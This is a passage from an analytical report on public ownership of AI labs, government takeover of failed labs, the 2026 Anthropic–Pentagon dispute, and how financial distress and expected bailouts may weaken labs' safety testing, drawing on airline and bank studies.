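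A 70% fall in value would not necessarily put OpenAI in distress. Its shares would still be worth $375 billion, so it could raise $20 billion by selling about 5% of the company, if investors were willing to buy.

Sanders's office says that if values fall, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would not lose any money it had spent, but a public fund that owned half of OpenAI would lose $437.5 billion if the company's value fell by 70%, and payments to the public would shrink.

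### Whether donated shares are a back door to a bailout

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suspects that OpenAI offered the stake because it needs help. In a July podcast, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby), he argues that investors would take a government stake as a sign that OpenAI will get federal contracts and "stay afloat", which would make it easier for the company to sell its shares to the public. He also says that OpenAI had raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its previous funding round. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, similarly suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

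Owning shares would give the government something to lose if OpenAI failed, but would not oblige it to save the company. Shareholders are not responsible for a company's debts, and the government could let its stake go to zero.

How much that matters depends on the size of the stake. Suppose a solvent lab runs short of cash, and its shares will be worth $100 billion if the government gives it $20 billion and nothing otherwise. A government with a 5% stake would spend $20 billion to save $5 billion, while one with 50% would save $50 billion. If the lab is insolvent, even a government with 50% has less to gain, because creditors benefit first.

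OpenAI's version would weaken the financial motive further if other labs joined. A fund that owned 5% of every lab might lose money on its OpenAI shares but gain on its Anthropic shares as customers switched. That protection would disappear in a slump that hit all the labs. The broader fund in OpenAI's April paper would hold up better, since it would also own companies that use AI and might benefit from cheaper models.

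Even a small public stake could give politicians a strong motive to rescue a lab. If the shares were in Trump Accounts, millions of parents would see their children's balances fall when a lab got into trouble, and would know whom to blame. A yearly payment that people had come to expect would create similar pressure. Voters would have much less reason to care if the Treasury held the stake quietly and the gains went into general revenue.

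Officials also have cheaper ways to help than a $20 billion gift. After the government took its stake in Intel, Lutnick called technology leaders, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to press them to consider Intel as a chip supplier, according to a New York Times account cited by Mallaby. Such calls cost taxpayers nothing directly and can raise the value of the government's shares. The government could similarly help OpenAI by giving it federal contracts or pressing other companies to buy its models. A 5% stake is more likely to lead to this kind of help than to a cash bailout, and the help could begin long before the lab was in distress.

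Sanders's bill bars the fund's money from going to an insolvent AI company or being used to prevent one from failing. But the ban covers only the fund, so Congress could still vote to rescue a lab with other money. It would have a much stronger financial reason to do so than under OpenAI's plan, because the public would own half the company.

### The case against public stakes and the supporters' reply

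The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every version of these plans. It argues that once the government owns part of some companies, officials will start deciding which firms and technologies deserve support, and the companies will put more effort into pleasing officials and less into competing. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who helped to abolish the federal board that set airline routes and fares. Kahn had earlier observed that regulators responsible for keeping a service running come to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies that already provide it. His observation also supports Mallaby's suspicion, since officials who saw a lab's survival as the public interest would find it hard to let the lab fail.

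R Street's most distinctive objection is that a government with influence over a lab could press it to change what its models say about politics, at a time when AI models increasingly shape what people read and write. R Street cites the U.S. Steel golden share, which the administration used to keep a plant open, and the Federal Communications Commission's threats against broadcasters over their news coverage and jokes. The commission made those threats without owning any part of the broadcasters, which partly undercuts the argument about ownership. A stake with votes and board seats, like Sanders's, would still give officials a more direct way to press a lab, but a small stake without votes would add much less to the power they already have.

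R Street also expects public ownership to slow American labs in their race with China. The evidence for this is mixed. The Chinese government has invested in AI companies for more than a decade, often in return for some say in their decisions. In a study cited by the Congressional Research Service, 71% of Chinese AI firms with both state and private venture funding got the state money first. Chinese labs are now the Americans' main rivals, so state investment has not prevented their progress, though it may not have caused it.

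Supporters reply that the public already bears much of the risk. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks federal stakes for the Council on Foreign Relations, says on Mallaby's podcast that without shares or warrants, taxpayers carry "basically only downside". Hillman was speaking of deals like the Chrysler rescue, in which the government risks its own credit. His argument does not apply directly to a donation, where taxpayers put in nothing. The risks they already bear are indirect, such as losing their jobs to AI, or a crash whose costs, as the Congressional Research Service notes, could fall broadly on society.

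A public stake in AI labs would help protect people against job losses from AI's success, but would do little for them if the labs failed. If AI does so well that it replaces many workers, the labs' shares should be worth a great deal, and the public's stake would gain value just when people needed it. In a crash, the shares would lose most of their value at the same time as people lost their jobs and savings.

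A 5% stake is small even as a hedge against the companies' success. Mallaby calculates that 5% of the 12 largest American AI companies, broadly defined to include Apple, would give each American under 18 a one-time sum of a bit less than $20,000. That would help with a year or two of college but would not replace the earnings from a career.

R Street prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every company. A tax on profits would give officials no votes in a company and no shares to protect. It would also raise nothing from OpenAI while the company loses money. Shares would give the public a claim on OpenAI's future profits now, but they would raise no money either until the company pays a dividend or the government sells them.

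## Taking over a failed lab

A donated stake would leave a lab's managers in charge and bring the lab no cash. If the lab later ran out of money, the government could consider taking over the whole company. Congress has never passed a law for taking over an AI developer, so the government would have to buy the company by agreement, pass a new law, buy the company out of bankruptcy, or rely on emergency powers.

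### Buying a lab or taking it by law

To buy a lab by agreement, the government would need the consent of the lab's board and shareholders, and Congress would have to provide the money. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also bars federal agencies from acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically allows it.

The government could buy a failed lab's shares cheaply, but the lab would keep its debts. If the government bought all the shares of the insolvent lab in the earlier example for a dollar, the lab would still owe $40 billion against $30 billion of assets, and unpaid lenders could seize its chips. To keep the lab running, the government would have to provide at least $10 billion or persuade the creditors to accept less than they are owed.

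Congress could instead pass a law transferring the lab to the federal government without its owners' consent. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for property the government takes, which courts usually set at the market price. The market price of an insolvent lab's shares could be close to nothing, but the owners would argue that a panic, or the threat of a takeover, had pushed it down. Such disputes can last for years. In 1976 the government moved the lines of several bankrupt railroads into a new company, Conrail, and it did not settle with the largest, Penn Central, until about five years later, for $2.1 billion.

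A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review interprets the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning. It expects a direct takeover to raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and antitrust that nobody could resolve quickly.

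Bankruptcy avoids some of these problems. A company in Chapter 11 can sell its main assets within weeks if a judge approves, and the buyer takes them free of most old debts. The government could bid like anyone else. If it paid $30 billion for the assets in the example, the creditors would bear the $10 billion shortfall. It could also choose which computing contracts to take over. The main risk is that a rival could outbid it.

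### Emergency powers and the steel case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman tried the fastest route to a takeover by ordering his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had acted unlawfully, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him this power. The workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

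Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest group because Congress had set other procedures for such disputes.

A president who seized an AI lab today would probably have a weak case too. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let presidents requisition property under certain conditions, which Truman's government admitted it had not met. Congress let that part of the act expire in 1953. A judge could reasonably conclude that Congress does not want presidents to have that power.

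The rest of the act, most of which Congress has to renew every few years, gives the government three main powers. It can require a company to accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders. It can lend money, guarantee loans and promise to buy products. And it can demand information, which President Biden did in 2023 when he required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests. None of these powers transfers a company's shares or lets officials run it. An order to fill defense contracts first would also be useless if the lab could not pay its staff, though a loan under the act might help.

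It is less clear whether the act can force a lab to change its product. The regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. A lab could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a product it does not sell. Former frontier lab employee jhallard adds in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that officials would struggle even to specify such a model, because nobody fully understands how a model's abilities relate to the training that shapes its behavior.

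### The takeovers of 2008 and 2009

During the financial crisis the US government took control of four very large companies by three different methods.

| Company | How the government took control | Its stake | Old shareholders | Exit | Result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Emergency loan, September 2008 | 79.9%, later 92% | Kept about 20%, later 8% | Sold its last shares in December 2012 | Gain of $22.7 billion |
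| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Conservatorship, September 2008 | Preferred shares, plus warrants for 79.9% of the ordinary shares | Kept their shares but lost control and dividends | None by the end of 2025 | Paid in $191 billion and received $301 billion by 2019 |
| General Motors | Purchase out of bankruptcy, July 2009 | 60.8% of a new company | Lost everything | Sold its last shares in December 2013 | Loss of $11.2 billion |

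The Federal Reserve offered to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion at a high interest rate, in return for the 79.9% stake and a new chief executive. Total commitments later reached $182 billion. Some of the money went to banks that had bought protection from AIG against mortgage losses, and those banks were paid in full.

A company run by AIG's former chief executive, Hank Greenberg, sued over the lost shares. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take them but awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. An appeals court threw out the case in 2017, ruling that only AIG could have brought the claim. The shareholders of a failed lab would have similar trouble showing that they lost money in a takeover.

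The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home loans, put both companies into conservatorship. It took over the powers of their directors and shareholders and replaced both chief executives, while the shares continued to trade. In 2012 the government changed the terms to receive nearly all the companies' profits. The Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' main challenge in 2021, but a jury awarded them $612 million in a separate case in 2023. The conservatorship began over a weekend but had not ended 17 years later, partly because ending it requires settling what the government and the old shareholders each own.

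The 2009 rescue of General Motors is the closest model for taking over a failed lab. The US government was already GM's lender and had forced out its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March. When GM filed for bankruptcy in June, a new company financed mainly by the US government bought the brands and factories it wanted. The sale closed 40 days after the filing and left the old company with the unwanted plants and most of the debt. A health fund for retired workers got 17.5% of the new company, Canada and Ontario got 11.7%, and the old company's bondholders and other unsecured creditors got 10%.

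The government could not simply repeat these takeovers at an AI lab. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has barred the Federal Reserve from making an emergency loan to a single failing company. The conservatorship law used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac covers only housing finance companies. The money for General Motors came from the 2008 bank rescue fund, which has closed. A bankruptcy sale is still possible, but Congress would have to fund it.

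### What the new owner would get

The model weights would be the easiest asset to transfer, because they are files. But the government might not be the only one with the right to use them. For example, an October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, and bankruptcy law generally lets a company keep using technology it has licensed. The new owner would also soon have to train a new model to stay at the frontier.

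A successful takeover would depend on keeping the lab's staff. The government cannot force them to work, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. jhallard argues that much of a lab's most valuable knowledge is unwritten and that labs have no reliable recipe for a good model. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

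In jhallard's imagined government takeover of Anthropic, senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, leave first because they have strong convictions and enough money to quit. Others follow when their shares lose value, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind. However, the scenario starts with officials coercing a healthy company. Employees of a bankrupt lab would already have lost their shares and might welcome an owner who could pay them, especially in a slump when few rivals were hiring.

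Staff may also become less important. jhallard points out that labs are trying to automate their own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure. If 15 executives ran the lab and most of its research were automated, it would resemble a defense contractor, which the government knows how to manage. On this argument, a takeover would be more likely to succeed the longer the government waited.

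The lab rents most of its computers, so the government would not own them after a takeover. It would have to keep paying rent, buy the machines or do without them. In a slump it could probably negotiate lower rents, because the owners would have few other customers.

Customers who distrusted a government owner, or doubted that the lab would keep up with its rivals, could leave when their contracts ended. If OpenAI lost customers who provide a fifth of its revenue, the new owner would have to replace about $10 billion a year or cut spending by that much.

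Foreign investors would complicate a takeover by law more than a purchase in bankruptcy. The investment funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX and Japan's SoftBank have invested in OpenAI. The US free trade agreement with Singapore requires compensation for seized investments and lets investors bring claims in international arbitration. If a bankruptcy judge had approved a sale at the best available price, the investors would have little left to claim.

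### A national AI lab and a computing utility

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have offered the fullest plan for a failed lab. In an August 2026 Guardian essay, republished on Schneier on Security, they argued that the United States should take over OpenAI and Anthropic and run them as public agencies if investors decide the companies are worth nothing. In June, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), they did not oppose the senator's proposal outright but preferred other ways to reach its goals.

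Each company would split in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, with oversight from Congress. The computing part would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners, nationwide service and strict rules for balancing customers' fees against new investment. Executives and investors would get no payout, and salaries would follow civil service scales. The models would carry no advertising and train only on properly licensed data. The two labs would stop running competing training programs, which would save money and energy.

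Schneier and Sanders point to the public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. None competes at the frontier, so they show that a government can build useful models but not that it can run an organization like OpenAI.

Both companies were still finding buyers for their shares in late 2026, so the crash that the plan is meant for may not happen.

A public lab could be expensive to run. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research portfolio at about $200 billion a year, and OpenAI expects to burn more than a fifth of that amount, $45 billion in cash, in 2026. The lab could spend much less by training fewer models, as Schneier and Sanders propose, but it would then probably fall behind private and Chinese rivals. That may be acceptable if the aim is a dependable public service, but it would defeat the purpose of a takeover meant to keep the country's lead.

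Pay is the weakest part of the plan. Civil service salaries are generally capped at around $200,000, while leading researchers can earn many times that. Schneier and Sanders accept that some researchers would leave. But outside contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and their employees are not civil servants. An AI laboratory run this way could pay more than the civil service, though still far less than the top private salaries.

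Advocates of public AI hope that people who believe in the mission will work for less. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood, in *The national security case for public AI*, calls one version of this argument nonsensical and suspects that the people making it have never worked on both sides of technology. OpenAI's history gives the advocates some support, since it attracted leading researchers as a nonprofit, before it could offer them great wealth. But those researchers chose its mission, and staff who joined a private company may not feel the same about a federal agency.

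### A public cloud from bankrupt data centers

Ramzanali would leave the labs alone and have federal, state or local governments buy only bankrupt data centers. Courts might auction the buildings, chips and on-site power plants at large discounts. Governments could then offer computing at a reasonable price alongside private cloud companies, much as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company founded in the 1930s, provides electricity.

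The buyers could be the national laboratories and the state computing centers that already run supercomputers. Ramzanali proposes connecting the new machines to the National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation pilot program that offers researchers computing time. The program relies partly on commercial clouds, and critics have warned that it strengthens the few companies that own them. Public data centers would reduce this dependence. Ramzanali also warns public bidders against driving up the auction price, because taxpayers would lose the bargain and the extra money would go to creditors.

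This plan avoids most of the difficulties of taking over a lab. A data center has no star researchers to lose, an auction sets its price, and the government does not have to decide what a model may output or do. The plan's drawbacks are running costs and the short life of AI chips. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour, before staff and repairs. Researchers can still do a lot with old chips, so the purchase makes sense if the price is low enough and Congress pays for the electricity.

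Ramzanali's plan also would not keep a frontier model in service. If OpenAI failed, a public cloud could run its models only if someone also bought the weights and hired people to maintain them. The plan could supply the computing part of Schneier and Sanders's plan, but not the research part.

### Objections to state ownership

*What AI nationalization could really look like*, Ufberg's June 2026 article in Fast Company, describes the views of Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank. Hammond finds the idea of the government buying the leading labs outright implausible, because they are so expensive and because the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. He is more open to a public fund that shares in the profits.

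The price objection applies mainly to healthy labs, since a bankrupt one might sell for a small fraction of its former value. The second objection is harder to answer, because a lab that has just failed has less money and fewer loyal staff, so it can lose less of either before it stops being useful.

The R Street Institute cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned companies suffer from political interference, unclear responsibility and waste. The rescue of General Motors shows that these problems can be avoided. The Obama administration replaced the company's leaders, said it would stay out of daily decisions and sold its shares within about four years. But it wanted little more than for the company to survive and repay some of the money. A government that took over a lab to direct its research, or to supply the military, could not leave the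 managers alone in the same way.

### Control without ownership

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the United States was unlikely to nationalize its labs outright. They expected officials to gain control gradually, through soft nationalization, as AI became more important to national security. They described thirteen groups of tools, including monitoring labs' operations, limiting who may use their models, requiring security clearances for staff and, at the most extreme, buying shares.

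Cheng and Katzke's argument depends on the difference between owning a lab and controlling it. A government worried about cyberattacks, weapons and China needs a say over a few uses of AI, but it doesn't need to run a chatbot business or compensate thousands of shareholders. They therefore expected full nationalization only as a last resort. Critics replied that the legal and financial obstacles would matter much less to a government truly frightened of superintelligence.

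Two disputes in 2026 tested the idea. The first was between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes it in detail. Defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million. That fall the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

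On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

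Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, and the results so far partly conflict. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. It also found that the ban on contractors' unrelated business went beyond the law, but accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

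In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold a separate order, issued under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude in the department's systems as a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

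The dispute supports part of Cheng and Katzke's account. The government used its purchasing power long before it considered ownership, and it threatened to go further when the lab resisted. But it didn't get the control it wanted. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Defense Department was about to move its classified work to other suppliers. By punishing Anthropic, the department had lost access to Claude. The loss of Pentagon business didn't ruin the company, whose revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters.

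The second dispute suggests that export controls are a stronger tool. They let officials restrict one of the world's most advanced models without owning any shares in the lab. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to certain models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026). The Cairo Review links the restriction on one of them, Claude Fable 5, to official concern about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The government gave no public evidence. It lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 after several weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

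The White House has also created a voluntary process in which labs give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now regard early access as expected. It names four developments that could push Washington toward tighter control: a dangerous new capability, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. It does not list bankruptcy, and soft nationalization does little to help a lab that has run out of money.

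### What ownership would add

The government can already refuse to buy a lab's models, restrict exports, demand information and put its own orders first. These powers mostly let it block a company's actions or get priority for what the company already makes. An owner can also decide which models the company trains, appoint its managers, set prices and keep an unprofitable service running. In the Pentagon dispute, an owner could have dropped Anthropic's two restrictions by replacing the board, though it would still have needed engineers willing to do any retraining.

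Ownership would also remove a legal obstacle. Anthropic won in California because it was a private critic with First Amendment rights. A lab under government control would have little reason to sue, and its managers could lose their jobs if they tried. But full public ownership would bring new legal limits. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the passenger railroad Amtrak counts as part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because Congress created it for public goals and the government has permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Users of a permanent national AI lab could therefore argue that it was censoring them. A lab that the government owned only temporarily, as it did General Motors, might escape that rule.

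For a healthy lab, these additions would rarely justify a trillion-dollar purchase. A purchase is easier to justify once a lab has failed, because a regulator cannot order a bankrupt company to keep its models running or its researchers employed unless someone pays for it. If another company was ready to take over, the government could cover those expenses with a temporary loan or a contract. Ownership becomes more useful when no acceptable buyer exists, or when the only bidders already dominate the market.

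## How distress and expected rescue change a lab's care for safety

A lab that is running out of money may become less careful long before anyone takes it over. Its owners and managers still decide when to release a model and how long to test it, and they may have little left to lose.

### Why the owners of a failing company gamble

Suppose a lab owes its lenders $20 billion and must choose between two plans. The careful plan leaves the lab worth $15 billion for certain. The gamble has a 20% chance of making it worth $60 billion and an 80% chance of making it worth nothing.

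| | Careful plan | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lab | $15 billion | 0.2 × $60 billion = $12 billion |
| Lenders receive | $15 billion | 0.2 × $20 billion = $4 billion |
| Shareholders receive | $0 | 0.2 × $40 billion = $8 billion |

The gamble destroys $3 billion of value on average, but the shareholders still prefer it because they gain $8 billion while the lenders lose $11 billion. The shareholders can't lose more than their shares, which would be worthless under the careful plan anyway.

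This can happen even at a solvent lab. If the lab owes *D* billion dollars, and *D* is less than 15, the careful plan gives shareholders 15 − *D*, while the gamble gives them 0.2 × (60 − *D*) on average. The gamble is better for shareholders when the debt is above $3.75 billion. With $10 billion of debt, the careful plan would repay the lenders in full and leave shareholders $5 billion, but the gamble would give shareholders $10 billion on average.

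Lenders know that indebted firms have an incentive to gamble, so they write limits into their contracts, for example on further borrowing or on selling assets. Such limits work poorly for AI safety, because few lenders could tell whether a lab had tested a model properly. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised much of their money by selling shares, which weakens the incentive to gamble, but their long computing contracts strengthen it, because suppliers lose money much as lenders do if a lab fails.

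Managers may also refuse a gamble that would suit shareholders, because they care about their reputations or believe in the lab's mission. But a founder whose wealth is all in the lab's shares has the same payoffs as any other shareholder.

### Rushed releases and skipped tests

For a lab, the gamble could be releasing a model early. Suppose the lab must raise money within three months, and investors will fund it only if it has the best model on the market. It may survive if it releases its model now, but a rival may release first if the lab spends two of those months on safety tests.

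An early release can also hurt people who have no contract with the lab. If it adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. The owners of a nearly bankrupt lab have little reason to count that harm, because the victims could collect little from a company without assets, which lawyers call judgment-proof.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) applies a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric to frontier labs. In the model, a company can go bankrupt because its profits are too low or because it has to pay for an accident. Either way, the owners lose the company's future profits as well as its current assets, so they want it to survive. If they mainly fear an accident bill, they may take even more care than a company with unlimited money would. If they mainly fear low profits, they take less care than would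 be expected just from the company's inability to pay in full for a large accident, because spending on precautions makes bankruptcy more likely.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, thinks low profits are a more pressing fear at many labs than a rare catastrophe, which seems remote by comparison. A startup that falls behind can lose its investors, and must then close or sell itself to owners who want faster growth.

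Evans and Gilpatric built their model with pollution in mind and assume that precautions don't increase sales. That assumption fits only part of AI safety. Customers want factually accurate answers, so even a distressed lab has reason to work on accuracy. They are much less likely to pay extra for a lower chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt strangers. A distressed lab would therefore be most likely to cut tests for dangerous capabilities and research on controlling future systems.

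### Moral hazard and the soft budget constraint

An expected rescue can make the gamble easier to finance. Suppose the government has guaranteed the lab's $20 billion of debt. Under the careful plan, taxpayers pay the $5 billion shortfall. Under the gamble, they have an 80% chance of paying $20 billion, or $16 billion on average. The lenders are repaid either way, so they have no reason to object. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

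The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem in his country's socialist economy, where the state routinely covered the losses of the firms it owned. He called it the soft budget constraint. A firm with a hard budget constraint has to cut its costs or close if it keeps spending more than it earns. One with a soft constraint may do better by lobbying officials than by improving its business. The constraint can be soft even if the state has promised nothing, as long as the firm expects help.

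That expectation can be reasonable even when the government sincerely opposes bailouts. Suppose a lab has spent $50 billion on a project that needs another $10 billion to finish and will then bring in $30 billion. The project loses $30 billion, and no sensible government would have approved it at the start. But once the $50 billion is spent, spending another $10 billion to get $30 billion is a good deal. Lenders can predict that officials will think this way. Trout argues, for similar reasons, that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail.

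Lenders who expect a rescue charge less for risk. In the earlier example of a data center loan, lenders expected to lose $3 a year on every $100 and needed an interest rate of about 8% to match a safe loan at 5%. If they think the government is 50% likely to cover a default, they expect to lose only $1.50 and can charge 6.5%. If they are certain of a rescue, they can charge 5% however risky the borrower is, whereas with no rescue expected, a company that doubled its chance of default from 5% to 10% a year would have to pay about 11%.

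A rescue that wipes out shareholders, as General Motors' did, still leaves moral hazard among lenders. The banks that had bought protection from AIG were paid in full in 2008, and lenders who expect the same treatment have little reason to watch a borrower closely. To reduce moral hazard, a rescue has to impose losses on creditors as well as owners.

It is unclear how much of this is already happening in AI. The Trump administration ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, but an interest rate doesn't show whether the lender believed the administration. If a lab's borrowing costs stayed low while its finances got worse, that would suggest lenders expected a rescue, though it could also mean they were too optimistic about the lab.

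### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines provide some of the best evidence on whether financial trouble makes companies less safe, because they publish their finances and find it hard to hide an accident. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) from the year before, so that the cost of an accident wouldn't distort the result. She also adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time such as better technology.

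A 7.6-percentage-point increase in the margin was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident in every four million flights.

Chance alone could produce an estimate this large about 7% of the time, but the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. That makes it less likely that good management explains both profits and safety, and more likely that the money itself mattered.

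The effect was strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest ones. She suggests that large carriers may raise money more easily or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may supervise them more tightly. Reports of dangerous events short of accidents show a similar pattern. From 1981 to 1986, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reports at small airlines. At large ones, higher profits were associated with more reports, perhaps partly because airlines differ in how much they report.

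However, a later study by Peter Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to save money on safety to reach it.

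If the same is true of AI, a lab slightly short of the revenue it promised investors could be a bigger worry than one that has already missed its target badly. But neither study directly measures how close a company is to bankruptcy, so Madsen's result doesn't rule out that a company about to default would gamble.

The airline evidence applies only partly to labs. It shows that money can affect safety even in an industry with strict rules and strong commercial reasons to avoid accidents. Labs have no equivalent of the FAA, so the effect might be stronger for them. But a plane crash usually hurts the airline's own passengers and its future sales, while an AI accident could mainly hurt people who never used the product. The size of the effect doesn't apply to labs, because their finances are too different. Average margins for small, medium and large airlines in Rose's sample were between about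 −1% and 2% in the early 1980s, whereas OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was 109% of its revenue.

### What banks did after the 2008 bailout

The 2008 bank rescue gives better evidence on expected help, because some banks asked for money and did not get it. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, compared banks that regulators approved for federal aid with similar banks that they turned down. The aid came from a program that invested $205 billion in bank shares. In the working-paper version of the study, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) report these changes at approved banks relative to the banks that regulators had refused:

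- They approved more mortgages that were large for the borrower's income, by 4.9 percentage points.
- The average interest rate on their loans rose by 23.1%, a sign that they were lending to riskier borrowers.
- Their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose by 13.6% relative to their assets.
- Their risk of default nevertheless rose by 21.4%.

The approved banks did not lend noticeably more than the others. They made riskier loans and bought riskier securities within the same broad categories, so they appeared to be getting safer by the ratios regulators watched.

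Some banks were approved for government aid but never received it, and their risk-taking rose about as much as that of banks that did. Duchin and Sosyura conclude that moral hazard probably contributed, since these banks had no new cash to invest but had learned that the government was willing to support them.

Regulators may have approved banks that were about to become riskier anyway. To reduce this problem, Duchin and Sosyura matched banks with similar finances and used the banks' local ties to politicians on the House finance committees to predict which would get approval. The results were similar.

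Other studies of the same rescue disagree about how widespread the effect was. In 2013 the economists Lamont Black and Lieu Hazelwood found that new loans became riskier at large banks that took the aid but safer at small ones. Allen Berger, Raluca Roman and John Sedunov later found that the program reduced the danger banks posed to the financial system. Their result does not rule out more moral hazard, because a rescue can calm a crisis and still encourage banks to take more risk later.

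Esade's *Risky business* summarizes a study by Del Viva and colleagues that covers a much longer period, 1980 to 2014, and supports the moral hazard explanation. They found that bailouts encouraged risk-taking and made bank shares more like lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain. The gamble in the earlier example would also make a lab's shares more like lottery tickets.

All these studies measure financial risk, not physical safety. A lab that expected a rescue might sign larger computing contracts without testing its models any less. But larger contracts would raise its fixed costs, which would put it under more pressure to release products quickly. The finding about ratios may be the most relevant to AI, because a rescued lab could run every test that officials had listed and spend less on unlisted hazards.

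### How labs have treated their safety commitments

No frontier lab is publicly known to have come close to bankruptcy, so evidence from the labs mostly concerns competition. It shows that labs have relaxed safety commitments even while raising record amounts of money.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, according to a review panel for the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence. Anthropic received the panel's highest grade, a C+. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the companies have published fuller safety frameworks, but finds that some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent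 audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Competition explains the retreat at Google DeepMind and Meta better than distress does, since their parent companies are very profitable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that labs write their own commitments and can change them without anyone's consent. When one lab lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) finds that Meta has many bodies and procedures for responsible AI, but that pressure to release products has weakened their influence.

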